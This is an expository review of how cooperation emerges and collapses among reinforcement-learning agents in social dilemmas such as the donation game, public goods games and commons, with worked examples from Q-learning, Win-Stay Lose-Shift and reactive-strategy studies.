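# How Cooperation Emerges and Collapses Among Learning Agents in Social Dilemmas

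## Social dilemmas, learning agents and two kinds of collapse

A social dilemma is a situation where each participant does better by acting selfishly, yet all do worse if everyone acts that way. Fishing crews that share a stock of cod face one, and so do neighbours who all want a well-kept road but would each prefer the others to pay for it. Participants cooperate when they take the action that serves the group but leaves them individually worse off, and defect when they take the selfish one. Biologists, physicists, economists and computer scientists have all studied when cooperation arises and how long it lasts.

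A learning agent changes its behaviour in response to the results of its past behaviour, and it may start with no information that it is in a dilemma. Two research traditions study such agents, and *Collective cooperative intelligence* (Barfuss, Flack and colleagues, 2025) argues for combining them. Researchers in complex systems science prefer models small enough to solve on paper, in which "cooperate" is simply one of the available moves. Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning put programs that learn by trial and error into richer simulated worlds, where the programs have to discover what cooperating would consist of. These simulations take a lot of computation and are hard to interpret, which is one reason researchers keep returning to a few very simple games.

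### Three basic games

The donation game has two players. Each may pay a cost c to give the other a benefit b, where b is larger than c. A defector pays nothing and gives nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, the payoffs to you are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 2 | −1 |
| You defect | 3 | 0 |

Whatever the other player does, you gain 1 by defecting, because you save the cost. Both players can work this out, so both defect and get 0, when they could each have had 2 by cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of policies where no player can gain by changing only its own. The donation game is a special case of the prisoner's dilemma, which ranks the four outcomes the same way but allows other payoffs.

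Cooperators still do worse than defectors when players meet many others at random. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) shows that in a population of N players, a cooperator's average payoff is c + b/(N − 1) lower than a defector's. The second term arises because a cooperator cannot receive its own gift. The gap is the same however many players cooperate, so cooperation does not become advantageous once enough players adopt it.

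The public goods game extends the idea to n players. A public good is a benefit that everyone enjoys whether or not they contributed to it. Each player decides whether to put c into a pot, and the rules multiply the pot by a factor r and split the result equally among all n players. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) defines the game with r between 1 and n. Each contribution therefore increases the group's total payoff, but the contributor gets back only rc/n, which is less than c. With four players, c = 10 and r = 2, each player comes out 10 ahead if all contribute. If one holds out, the holdout gains 15 and the others gain 5 each. For a fixed r, the contributor's return shrinks as the group grows. With forty players, a contribution of 10 returns only 0.5 to the contributor.

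Defection is not the best reply in all of these dilemmas. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation in language models, includes a three-player game in which one volunteer is enough to provide the benefit for everyone. A lone volunteer gets 2.5 and the other two players get 4 each, but if nobody volunteers, all three get 0. A player therefore does best to volunteer only if nobody else does, since a second volunteer adds no benefit.

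The third game concerns a common-pool resource, a shared stock that is hard to fence off and that each user's harvest reduces for the others. In its simplest form:

next year's stock = this year's stock − total harvest + regrowth

Since regrowth usually depends on how much stock is left, overharvesting this year lowers next year's harvest for everybody. In the basic donation and public goods games, by contrast, each round starts afresh. A commons can also contain a public goods game. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues distinguish two forms of free-riding on a shared resource, which are taking too much from it and failing to contribute to its upkeep.

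### Hardin's pasture and Ostrom's reply

The best-known account of the commons, *The Tragedy of the Commons* by the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), is pessimistic. It describes a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds one animal keeps all the proceeds from its sale, a gain of nearly +1, but all the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his own loss is only a fraction of −1. He therefore keeps adding animals, as does every other herdsman, and Hardin concluded that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

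His figures need a small correction, because if an extra animal brings in 1 and does damage of 1, the group loses nothing. Suppose instead that the damage is 2, shared equally by ten herdsmen. The owner then nets 0.8, while the group as a whole loses 1. If all ten add an animal, each gains 1 but bears damage of 2, so all end up worse off.

Hardin had no faith in appeals to conscience. He pointed out that nobody prevents bank robbery by appealing to the robber's sense of responsibility. He proposed private property for resources that people can fence, and laws or taxes for those they cannot, which he called "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon".

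Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel Prize in economics, had spent years collecting cases in which users managed shared resources without either a state or a private owner. In 1999, Ostrom and colleagues judged tragedies of the commons "real, but not inevitable". They compared parts of the grassland that runs across northern China, Mongolia and southern Siberia. Mongolia had let herders keep their traditional group ownership and seasonal movement, and about a tenth of its pasture had degraded. About three-quarters had degraded in the Russian part, which was under state collectives, and more than a third in the Chinese part, which had gone from collectives to individual allotments. The three countries also differ in other ways, so this comparison can only suggest that property rules were the cause. The evidence from Nepal is better. Irrigation systems that farmers had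 built from mud, stone and trees, and ran by their own rules, supported more intensive cropping than government systems with concrete and steel headworks. Government ownership was also associated with worse water delivery, even after the researchers controlled for the size of the system, the slope of the land and differences in farmers' income.

Ostrom (2000), in *Reformulating the Commons*, described many self-governing communities that had done well over long periods and others that failed to act while their forests and inshore fisheries declined. Her group also agreed with Hardin that a valuable resource will degrade if it stays open to all with no enforced rules. Hardin later remarked that he should have written about the "unregulated" commons. Whether users can get themselves out of that condition remains in dispute. Unlike Hardin's herdsmen, who only calculate, Ostrom's users talk,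 watch one another, build reputations and punish cheats. She and her colleagues expected users to succeed more often when they depend on the resource, can measure its condition easily and start with some trust in each other.

Most of the simple learning agents that researchers study start with none of those advantages. Software may also remove some of the obstacles that used to protect a commons by accident. Hardin acknowledged that an open pasture can last for centuries while war, poaching and disease keep the herds small. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives a modern example: few people would telephone every restaurant in town to reserve a table, but an automated assistant could make all the reservations within minutes and let its user cancel all but one later.

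### How one agent learns

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to choose actions that bring more reward. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) describes this as a loop. The agent observes the current situation, or state, and takes an action. The environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, a number such as fish caught or points won. The agent then adjusts its policy, its rule for choosing an action given what it observes.

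The agent tries to maximise reward over time, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much later rewards count. A reward one step later counts γ times as much as the same reward now, a reward two steps later γ² times, and so on:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ can determine whether an agent conserves a shared resource. Suppose a fish left in the water today means two fish ten steps from now. Waiting is worth it only if 2γ¹⁰ is greater than 1, which requires γ above about 0.93, assuming nobody else catches the fish in the meantime.

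Q-learning is a widely used method of this kind. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every state s and action a, its estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action there. After each step it corrects one entry:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ available there. The term in brackets is the surprise, the difference between what the step now appears to be worth and what the agent expected. The learning rate α is the fraction of the surprise added to the old estimate. If the old estimate is 4, the reward is 2, the best entry in the new state is 5, and γ is 0.9, the step now appears to be worth 2 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.5 and the surprise is 2.5. With α at 0.1, the estimate rises by 0.25 to 4.25.

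An agent that always chose the action with the highest entry in its Q-table might never find out that another was better. Q-learners therefore usually explore by picking an action at random in a share ε of their decisions, called the exploration rate. In a social dilemma, a random defection looks the same to the other players as a deliberate one.

In an environment with fixed rules, a single Q-learner's estimates converge on the true values if it keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks at a suitable pace. Maisonhaute and colleagues give the usual condition on that pace. The successive values of α must add up to infinity, so that the agent can overcome a bad start, but their squares must add up to a finite number, so that its estimates settle.

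### Many agents learning at once

That guarantee fails when the other players are learning too. Each agent's reward depends on what all of them do, so the others are part of its environment, which changes whenever one of them updates its policy. Researchers call this the moving-target problem. Maisonhaute and colleagues illustrate it with rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who always plays rock, the best reply is always paper, but once the opponent learns to stop playing rock, that no longer holds. As *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) points out, an agent's expected return can shift even while its own policy stays the same.

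In a social dilemma, the shift can leave everyone worse off. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, two learners that start by cooperating half the time each average 1 point a round. Each learns that defecting earns 1 point more than cooperating, however often the other cooperates, and so defects more. By the time both cooperate in only one round in ten, their average has dropped to 0.2. Their payoffs fall without either making a mistake, because each learner's improvement makes the other's task less rewarding. The same thing happens on a larger scale to the skilled harvesters who empty their commons. Under some conditions, however, learners that remember earlier rounds and give enough weight to later ones can end up cooperating.

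Adding more agents creates two further difficulties. One is working out which agent's actions caused an outcome. Maisonhaute and colleagues imagine two agents that collect resources for a joint reward. If the first walks away from a resource just as the second picks one up, the first is rewarded and learns to walk away. Similarly, a fisher whose catch is falling can't tell whether the cause is its own overfishing or its neighbours'. The other difficulty is the number of possible combinations of actions, which reaches a million for six agents with ten actions each.

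Hammond and colleagues describe how, when one agent begins to over-exploit a resource, others often harvest more in response, depleting the stock faster than the first agent would alone.

### Evolution, experience and conversation

Behaviour can change over time in at least three ways, and the differences between them affect how far a result from one model applies to another.

In evolutionary models, successful strategies spread through a population by inheritance or imitation. Under one common version, the Fermi rule, a player compares its payoff with another player's and copies the other's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where d is the other's payoff minus its own and β sets how strongly this difference affects the choice. Players don't need to work out a strategy themselves, but Barfuss and colleagues note that copying assumes they can see each other's strategies and successes,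 and that what counts as success for one counts as success for another. The second assumption can fail when players' circumstances differ, as with a small farmer and a trawler owner.

A reinforcement learner needs only its own experience, but the equations that describe how a population's mix of strategies evolves can also describe how one learner's mix of actions changes. The choice of update rule can still change the outcome of the same game. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) covers a comparison of public goods games on a grid, in which Q-learners began to cooperate at a substantially lower multiplication factor than players who imitated others under the Fermi rule. Some models use agents that both imitate others and learn from their own experience.

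LLM agents, which use a large language model to make decisions, adapt differently. Training sets the model's internal parameters before the game begins, and in most experiments they stay fixed throughout. The text given to the model changes instead, and includes the rules, the record of earlier rounds and perhaps messages from other players. The model may respond to a defection in round three by defecting in round four without any retraining, but it loses that adaptation if the experimenter deletes the record. LLM agents also don't start from random play. Their training includes a great deal of human writing, some of it about fisheries and the prisoner's dilemma, so cooperation in the first round may come from this training rather than from experience of the game.

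### Two kinds of collapse

In this literature, "collapse" refers to two different events. Resource collapse means that the shared stock falls so low that it cannot recover. *The Drama of the Commons*, by Dietz, Dolšak and colleagues, gives the example of a fish population destroyed by overuse. Collapse of cooperation means that agents that had been cooperating start defecting, whether or not a stock is lost.

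Cooperation can collapse without a resource collapsing. The donation game, for example, has no shared resource to deplete. In a fishery, agents may stop limiting their catch and the stock may settle at a lower level, where catches are poor but regrowth still keeps up with them.

The reverse case is easier to overlook. Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each harvest grows by a fifth before the next. Four fishers take 4 tonnes each. This leaves 84 tonnes, which grows back to 100, so they can continue indefinitely. Then a disease halves the stock. This is a shock, meaning a sudden change from outside the agents' learning. The fishers keep taking 4 tonnes each. The stock before each harvest is then 50, 40.8, 29.8, 16.5 and 0.6 tonnes, and the fifth harvest empties the lake even though no fisher became greedier.

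Real cooperation would arguably have meant taking less after the disease, because when the stock changes, the same harvest can be restrained one year and ruinous the next. This is also a reason to record the stock and the agents' behaviour separately, as Barfuss and colleagues do in a small model where the environment is either prosperous or degraded and each agent has its own probability of cooperating. Average reward alone can't distinguish the two kinds of collapse, because it falls in both.

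## Two learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

In the smallest case, two Q-learners play the donation game with each other repeatedly. Whether they learn to cooperate depends heavily on whether they can remember the previous round, so this section starts with learners that cannot.

### A false equilibrium

A Q-learner with no memory keeps two estimates, Q(C) for cooperating and Q(D) for defecting. It expects the same future reward after either action, so accurate estimates would differ only by c, the cost of the gift. With b = 3 and c = 1, Q(C) would be 1 lower than Q(D). Mutual defection is therefore the only true equilibrium, however much the learners explore.

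Even so, *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* identifies a second state, in which both learners cooperate most of the time. It exists when

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

which is about 0.42 for these payoffs. (A learner that picks at random still hits on its preferred action half the time, so at ε = 0.1 it departs from that action in 5% of rounds.)

This state arises because a Q-learner corrects only the estimate for the action it has just taken. While both learners prefer cooperation, Q(C) stays up to date and Q(D) changes only when one of them explores. Those rare defections bring high rewards, so Q(D) rises slowly until it passes Q(C), and both learners switch to defection. Mutual defection earns them nothing, so Q(D) drops quickly while Q(C) barely changes. Q(D) soon falls below Q(C), and both learners switch back to cooperation.

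Because the two learners switch together, each misjudges the value of defection. At ε = 0.1, the paper's formulas imply that cooperation is the preferred action about 97% of the time. The partner cooperates in about 95% of the rounds where a learner cooperates, but in only about 62% of the rounds where it defects. Both actions therefore appear to earn about 1.85 a round, even though defecting would earn the learner 1 more in any single round.

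The same reasoning gives the threshold. For the two actions to look equally good, the partner's chance of cooperating has to be higher by c/b, here one third, in the rounds where the learner cooperates. Switching together can produce a difference of at most (1 − ε)², because random moves weaken the correlation between the learners' actions. The false equilibrium therefore requires (1 − ε)² to be greater than c/b. At ε = 0.5, (1 − ε)² is only 0.25. The learners then defect against cooperating partners often enough to learn the true payoff of defection, and the false equilibrium disappears.

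The analysis averages out the effects of chance and assumes that the two learners start with identical estimates. If those estimates are too low, the pair goes straight to defection.

### Two million rounds of temporary cooperation

With a different exploration rule, memoryless learners can cooperate for a very long time and then stop. A Boltzmann learner shifts its behaviour gradually as its estimates change, and cooperates with probability

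1/(1 + e^((Q(D) − Q(C))/T))

where a higher temperature T means more exploration. Goll, Heitzig and Barfuss (2025), in *Deterministic Model of Incremental Multi-Agent Boltzmann Q-Learning*, studied two such learners in a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. When only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0.

Earlier mathematical models of this case treated both estimates as if the learner corrected them after every round. In those models, with T = 1, the pair settles within a few hundred rounds on cooperating about 23% of the time, and the discount factor makes no difference. Goll and colleagues multiplied the correction to each action's estimate by the probability of taking that action, because a learner gets little information about an action it rarely takes. The 23% point remains the only equilibrium in their model, but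 learners may take an extremely long time to reach it or never reach it.

In one simulation with γ = 0.8, the learners began with cooperation probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7. They were soon cooperating almost all the time, and did so for about two million rounds before cooperation collapsed. One learner then defected almost constantly for a while, after which the pair oscillated indefinitely.

Physicists call a state metastable if it lasts very long without being an equilibrium. Cooperation lasts here because the learners almost never try defecting. Steady cooperation pushes Q(C) towards 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15. If Q(D) is still near zero by then, a learner defects only about once in three million rounds, and it needs many defections to correct its estimate of Q(D).

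The oscillations come from a similar lag. Suppose the second learner defects nearly all the time. As its outdated estimate for cooperation slowly catches up, it cooperates more, which makes both actions more rewarding for the first learner. Since the first learner defects more often than it cooperates, its Q(D) rises first and it almost stops cooperating. This lowers the value of both actions for the second learner, whose Q(D) falls first, so it cooperates even more. The two have now swapped roles, and the cycle repeats.

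A high discount factor makes these swings larger. It adds γ/(1 − γ) times the best expected payoff to the value of each action, which is four times that payoff at γ = 0.8. When this added amount changes, the estimate that the learner updates more often reflects the change first. At T = 1, the learners oscillate instead of converging once γ exceeds about 0.75, unless they start out exactly alike.

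High initial estimates lead ε-greedy learners into the false equilibrium, but the Boltzmann learners that started with very high estimates skipped the long cooperative phase. During that phase, an observer who recorded only the moves would have seen two million rounds of seemingly stable cooperation. Goll and colleagues therefore advise researchers to track the estimates as well, since some may keep drifting while behaviour looks settled.

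### Remembering the last round

Memory lets a learner punish its partner for defecting. The previous round has four possible outcomes, CC, CD, DC and DD, with the learner's own action written first. The Q-table now has eight entries, and there are sixteen ways to assign an action to each outcome.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* tests whether each of these policies is stable when both learners follow it. A policy is stable if, after every possible outcome, the action it prescribes earns more in the long run than the alternative, because small errors in the estimates then die out. When exploration is rare, only three policies pass this test. The table also includes two well-known policies that fail.

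| Policy | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Stable when exploration is rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Defect | D | D | D | D | Always |
| Grim Trigger | C | D | D | D | If γ > c/b |
| Win-Stay, Lose-Shift | C | D | D | C | If γ > c/(b − c) |
| Tit-for-Tat | C | D | C | D | Never |
| Always Cooperate | C | C | C | C | Never |

Under Grim Trigger, a learner cooperates only after mutual cooperation. If both keep cooperating, each earns b − c in every round, which is worth (b − c)/(1 − γ) in total. A learner that defects once gets b, but both defect from then on and it earns nothing more. Cooperation is the better choice if

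(b − c)/(1 − γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/b

With b = 3 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/3. After any other outcome, the partner will defect anyway, so cooperating would lower the learner's payoff by 1 and change nothing else.

Under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, also known as Pavlov, a learner cooperates if both made the same move last time and defects if they differed. A single defection again earns b. In the next round both defect and get nothing, and in the round after that they return to cooperation. The defector has therefore given up two rounds of mutual cooperation, worth (b − c)(1 + γ), in exchange for b. Cooperation is better if

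(b − c)(1 + γ) > b, which simplifies to γ > c/(b − c)

The threshold rises to 1/2 because the punishment lasts only one round, so the learner has to give more weight to that round. The policy also requires b to be more than twice c, since γ cannot exceed 1.

Tit-for-Tat, in which a player copies its partner's last move, is probably the best-known policy for this game, but it fails because a learner's best reply to it is a different policy. Cooperating lowers the learner's payoff by c now and makes the partner cooperate next round, which is worth γb. Neither amount depends on what happened in the last round. If γ is above 1/3, the learner does best to cooperate every time, even after the partner has defected, when Tit-for-Tat would retaliate. If γ is below 1/3, it does best to defect every time. It doesn't learn Tit-for-Tat in either case, and once one learner cooperates unconditionally, the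 other gains by defecting.

### Why Grim Trigger breaks down

These thresholds assume that learners hardly ever explore. With more exploration, Win-Stay, Lose-Shift sustains cooperation much better than Grim Trigger. At ε = 0.1, when two Grim Trigger players are cooperating, there is a nearly 10% chance each round that at least one defects by accident. They return to cooperation only if both cooperate by accident in the same round, which has a 0.25% chance, so in the long run both cooperate in only 2.5% of rounds. Two Win-Stay, Lose-Shift players with the same error rate both cooperate in about 82% of rounds, because they usually recover within two rounds.

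Exploration can also remove the incentive to follow Grim Trigger. After mutual defection, a learner that cooperates gives up 1 point for a small chance of restarting mutual cooperation, which happens if its partner cooperates by accident. If the learner gives future payoffs enough weight, that chance is worth taking. At ε = 0.1, the paper's exact conditions make Grim Trigger stable only for γ between about 0.39 and 0.97. Win-Stay, Lose-Shift has no upper limit, but its lower limit rises from 0.5 to about 0.65. If ε is above roughly 0.23, no value of γ makes Win-Stay, Lose-Shift stable.

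Always Defect remains stable throughout, so the conditions in the table show when learners could sustain cooperation, but not whether a pair that starts by defecting would ever start cooperating.

### How chance helps learners out of defection

Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, isolated the effect of chance. Their learners remember one round and use Expected SARSA, which is similar to Q-learning but values the next situation by averaging over the actions the learner might take there, instead of assuming it will take the best one.

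The first analysis removed chance from learning by giving each learner its exact average payoffs against its partner's current policy. Learners that replaced their whole policy with the best reply at every step almost never reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. At most 4 of the 256 possible pairs of policies led to it. Slower learners reached it more often, from up to 40–50% of random starting points when learning and exploration rates were below about 0.1.

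Barfuss and Meylahn then let the learners estimate payoffs from a limited number of rounds, which made the estimates less accurate. The learners played a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds with fixed policies, updated their estimates from the results, and played another batch. The share of pairs that learned to cooperate through Win-Stay, Lose-Shift rose above 80%, about twice the share without sampling error.

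Barfuss and Meylahn hypothesize that sampling errors occasionally knock a pair out of its current policy. If these errors dislodge defectors more easily than pairs playing Win-Stay, Lose-Shift, more and more pairs end up in the cooperative policy. The simulations fit this explanation, since the shares following Always Defect and Grim Trigger first rose and then fell, while the cooperative share kept growing. However, Barfuss and Meylahn have no mathematical theory of these jumps.

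*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* supplies such a theory for a simpler game, the Stag Hunt. In the version it uses, mutual cooperation pays 4 each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. Cooperation is the best reply to cooperation, so both outcomes are true equilibria even without memory. The random part of each update shrinks in proportion to 1/√B, where B is the number of rounds in a batch. The rates at which learners jump between the two equilibria fall much faster:

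- from defection to cooperation, roughly e^(−B/(16α))
- from cooperation to defection, roughly e^(−4B/α)

Doubling the batch thus squares the small probability of a jump, turning one in a hundred into one in ten thousand. With these payoffs, jumps into cooperation are far more common than jumps out of it, so the learners spend most of their time cooperating. Different payoffs could reverse that, since sampling noise does not by itself make cooperation more likely.

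Batch size has a less consistent effect in the prisoner's dilemma. Barfuss and Meylahn tried batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds and found no pattern that held across all settings. At moderate learning and exploration rates of 0.1 to 0.2, pairs quickly reached high cooperation with batches of 3,000 to 5,000 rounds. Pairs that learned in batches reached high cooperation after around 100,000 rounds, compared with about a million for pairs that updated after every round.

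Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that this slowness explains why an influential early experiment by Sandholm and Crites found so little cooperation between two learners. They think the experiment had too few rounds and too little exploration. Other learning rules can be much faster. In *Numerical analysis of a reinforcement learning model with the dynamic aspiration level*, Masuda and Nakamura (2011) simulated players that repeat an action if its payoff is higher than they have come to expect and tend to switch if it is lower. Many pairs cooperated within 100 rounds if the players reacted strongly to each result and adjusted their expectations slowly. But such a player is close to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift from the start, whereas a Q-learner has to discover that policy.

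### A proof for learners in self-play

Bertrand, Duque and colleagues proved in *Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2023; conference publication 2025) that ordinary Q-learning can move from Always Defect to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift in self-play, where a learner plays against a copy of itself and both use a single Q-table.

The proof is easiest to follow without exploration. Take b = 3, c = 1 and γ = 0.6, and start just after a round of mutual defection with these estimates:

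| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| After mutual cooperation | 3 | 4 |
| After mutual defection | 1 | 2 |

Defection has the higher estimate in all four rows, so both players defect. Each time, they earn 0, and the estimate for defecting after mutual defection falls from 2 towards 0. Once it drops below 1, they switch to cooperating after mutual defection.

The players still defect after mutual cooperation, so they now alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The entry for defecting after mutual cooperation falls from 4 towards 1.875, the true value of alternating from that point. When it drops below the entry for cooperating, which is 3, the players start to cooperate after mutual cooperation too, so they are now playing Win-Stay, Lose-Shift. They then cooperate in every round, and the entry for cooperating rises from 3 to 5, the value of cooperating for good.

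The starting estimate for cooperating after mutual defection must be higher than the true value of endless defection, or the players never try it. The estimate for cooperating after mutual cooperation must lie between 1.875 and 5 in this example. If it is below 1.875, the players keep alternating. Bertrand and colleagues suggest getting suitable values by first training the learner with completely random play. The learner then comes to prefer defection, but its estimates are inflated because its partner cooperated half the time.

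With exploration, if the learning rate and exploration rate are small enough, the theorem guarantees with high probability that the players reach either Win-Stay, Lose-Shift or the alternating policy that precedes it. In simulations of 2,000 rounds, no run at the highest exploration rate reached cooperation. Players in those runs departed from their preferred action 20% of the time, which is ε = 0.4 as defined here. Learners that used a small neural network instead of a table also reached Win-Stay, Lose-Shift.

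The most important assumption is that the players share a table. Without exploration, two players who use the same table always make the same move after a matching round, so neither ever exploits the other while they learn to cooperate. Learners in the false equilibrium benefit from matching moves in much the same way. But the self-play learners' final policy doesn't depend on the shared table, since Win-Stay, Lose-Shift remains the better choice for a player who can defect alone. Bertrand and colleagues also cite simulations by Barfuss and Meylahn, in which learners with separate tables occasionally changed policies but played Win-Stay, Lose-Shift most often.

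Optimistic initial estimates may matter less outside the proof. In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2023) simulated pairs of separate Q-learners over a wide range of payoffs. The boundary between payoffs that led to mostly cooperation and those that led to mostly defection was about the same whether the learners' initial estimates were high or low.

That boundary was stricter than the incentive condition for Grim Trigger. One reason is that the incentive condition leaves out how much a player loses by cooperating alone, which Schaefer found to matter a good deal. A learner cooperates alone fairly often while it is still working out what to do, and large losses drive it back to defection. Across different payoffs, people's cooperation rates in laboratory experiments had correlations above 0.8 with the learners' rates, though this doesn't show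 that people learn in the same way.

*A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* similarly maps how cooperation depends on the learners' own settings. Two Q-learners cooperated most when they had a high discount factor and a low learning rate, which preserved more of their past experience. Near the boundaries between the regions of high cooperation, low cooperation and full defection, one learner could earn noticeably more than the other.

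### Is it really cooperation?

If cooperating means taking the action that helps the group but lowers the learner's own payoff, all these learners cooperate. Even in the false equilibrium, each learner earns about 1.85 a round at ε = 0.1, compared with 0.1 when both prefer defection. Someone who needed the two programs to work together only briefly might not care why they did so.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* nevertheless dismisses this state as a product of too little exploration and biased estimates. Bertrand and colleagues likewise distinguish cooperation that rests on retaliation from the cooperation of memoryless learners, which cannot respond to a defection. This distinction is useful for predicting what one learner would do if it were given accurate estimates and allowed to change its policy. It would defect at once and profit in the false equilibrium or during the two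 million rounds of Boltzmann cooperation, but it would keep cooperating under Win-Stay, Lose-Shift with a high enough γ.

Requiring cooperation to be independent of all learning settings would be too strict, since even Win-Stay, Lose-Shift needs limited exploration and a high discount factor, and learners may need some luck with their samples to find it. The discount factor is part of the learner's objective, so it helps determine whether cooperation is worthwhile, whereas batch size affects only whether the learner discovers that it is. In the false equilibrium, low exploration keeps the learner from discovering that defection yields a higher reward, so low exploration is a poor basis for relying on the resulting cooperation.

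A policy that passes this test can still do badly against some partners. For example, a player that sticks to Win-Stay, Lose-Shift against a constant defector cooperates every second round and loses 0.5 a round on average. The defector averages 1.5, less than the 2 it could have earned by cooperating.

### Learners that anticipate each other

All the learners so far treat their partner as part of the surroundings. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a learner, known as LOLA, that takes into account how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns. An ordinary learner adjusts its policy θ₁ to increase its expected return V₁(θ₁, θ₂), with the partner's policy θ₂ held fixed. A LOLA learner increases

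V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂)

where Δθ₂ is the partner's expected next update, which itself depends on θ₁. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA learners came to play something close to Tit-for-Tat, while pairs of ordinary learners mostly defected. Tit-for-Tat is not a best reply to itself among ordinary learners, but a sufficiently patient partner that learns against it will learn to cooperate, and LOLA learners take that benefit into account. The original method needs the partner's policy, or an estimate of it, and assumes that the partner learns in the ordinary way.

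In *Multi-Agent Cooperation through Learning-Aware Policy Gradients*, Meulemans and colleagues (2025) trained learning-aware agents that need no formula for their partner's next update. The agents instead observe a long history of play, in which the partner's learning is visible. Agents trained only against ordinary learners learned to extort them, but agents whose training partners also included other learning-aware agents learned to cooperate.

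## Populations of learners: partners, neighbours and learning speeds

When two learners play only each other, a defector faces its partner's response. In a larger population, its next partner may be another learner that doesn't know about the defection. Cooperation then depends on which learners meet, what they can find out about each other and, more surprisingly, how much their learning speeds differ.

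### Slow learners preserve reciprocity

A reactive strategy consists of two probabilities: p, the chance of cooperating after the other player cooperated, and q, the chance of cooperating after the other player defected. Always Defect is (0, 0), Always Cooperate is (1, 1) and Tit-for-Tat is (1, 0). Generous Tit-for-Tat always cooperates after cooperation and sometimes cooperates after defection, so its p is 1 and its q is between 0 and 1.

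Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, simulated 2,500 learners that each played a long donation game with every other learner, with b = 1 and c = 0.5. After each set of games, every learner used gradient ascent, moving its p and q a little in the direction that would raise its own average payoff fastest. The learning rate set the size of the move. All learners in one population had a rate of 0.2, while rates in the other were spread evenly between 0.01 and 0.39, with the same average.

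Whether it pays to cooperate more depends on how strongly the other players respond. Suppose your partner has p = 0.9 and q = 0.2. Its degree of reciprocity, r = p − q, is 0.7, so if you cooperate in 10 more rounds out of every 100, it cooperates in 7 more. This costs you 10c and brings you 7b. More cooperation therefore pays if

r > c/b

which means r above 0.5 here. If the other players respond less than that, a selfish learner lowers both its p and its q.

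Both populations started with random strategies, whose average r is zero, so at first all the learners became less reciprocal and less forgiving. The fastest were soon defecting almost unconditionally, so the slower ones were learning against opponents who hardly ever cooperated. Against such opponents p is rarely used, and a learner gains almost nothing by lowering it. The model keeps all probabilities between 0.001 and 0.999, so in a population of complete defectors q falls 999 times as fast as p. Slow learners that had started with a high p therefore still had it when their q had fallen close to zero, which left them close to Tit-for-Tat.

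The population with equal learning rates had lost more of its reciprocity by this point, and it went on to Always Defect. In the mixed population, the remaining reciprocators could rebuild cooperation because they affect each other's incentives far more than they affect a defector's. When nobody forgives, an opponent with reciprocity r₂ changes the incentive of a learner with reciprocity r₁ in proportion to

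(br₂ − c)(1 + r₂)/(1 − r₁r₂)²

One opponent at 0.9 outweighs 42 complete defectors for a learner at 0.9, but fewer than two for a learner at 0.1. The reciprocators therefore became more cooperative first, and the defectors followed.

By step 5,800, every learner in the mixed population had the highest possible p, and average forgiveness had reached 0.41. Forgiveness then rose slowly towards 1 − c/b, or 0.5. When forgiveness reaches that level, r equals c/b, so a player earns the same whatever it does and has no reason to change. Players then earn about 0.499 a round, almost the maximum, compared with 0.0005 in a population of defectors.

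Wolfe and Plotkin also swapped the learning rates after forgiveness had collapsed. The mixed population still became generous when they gave all its members the same low rate, and the equal-rate population still ended in defection when they gave it varied rates. So variation in speed matters during the initial decline, when it protects existing reciprocity, but it can't create reciprocity in a population that starts without any.

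The generous state is vulnerable to shocks. If players become slightly more forgiving, r falls below c/b and defection yields a higher payoff than cooperation. Wolfe and Plotkin proved that a population with equal learning rates never returns to the generous state after such a shock. They also ran 500 simulations each for populations with equal and mixed learning rates, shifting the strategies of a random share of players in random directions. Every player in the mixed-rate populations regained full reciprocity, but no player in the equal-rate populations did.

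The benefit of cooperation still has to be large enough relative to its cost, and for some payoffs no amount of variation in learning rates helped. Results were also less predictable in groups of 10 than in groups of 1,000. Small random errors in the updates also led a population with equal learning rates to generous cooperation, much as sampling errors helped pairs of Q-learners. The model's least realistic assumption is probably that each learner knows exactly how a change in its strategy would affect its average payoff against the whole population.

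### Learning over whole strategies

Learners can also choose between complete strategies instead of adjusting one gradually. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* simulated learners who each had 100 reactive strategies to choose from and increasingly favoured those that earned more against the current population. The payoffs were b = 5 and c = 1. Always Defect was the first strategy to become the most common, followed later by Tit-for-Tat and then by a Generous Tit-for-Tat with p = 0.99 and q = 0.24.

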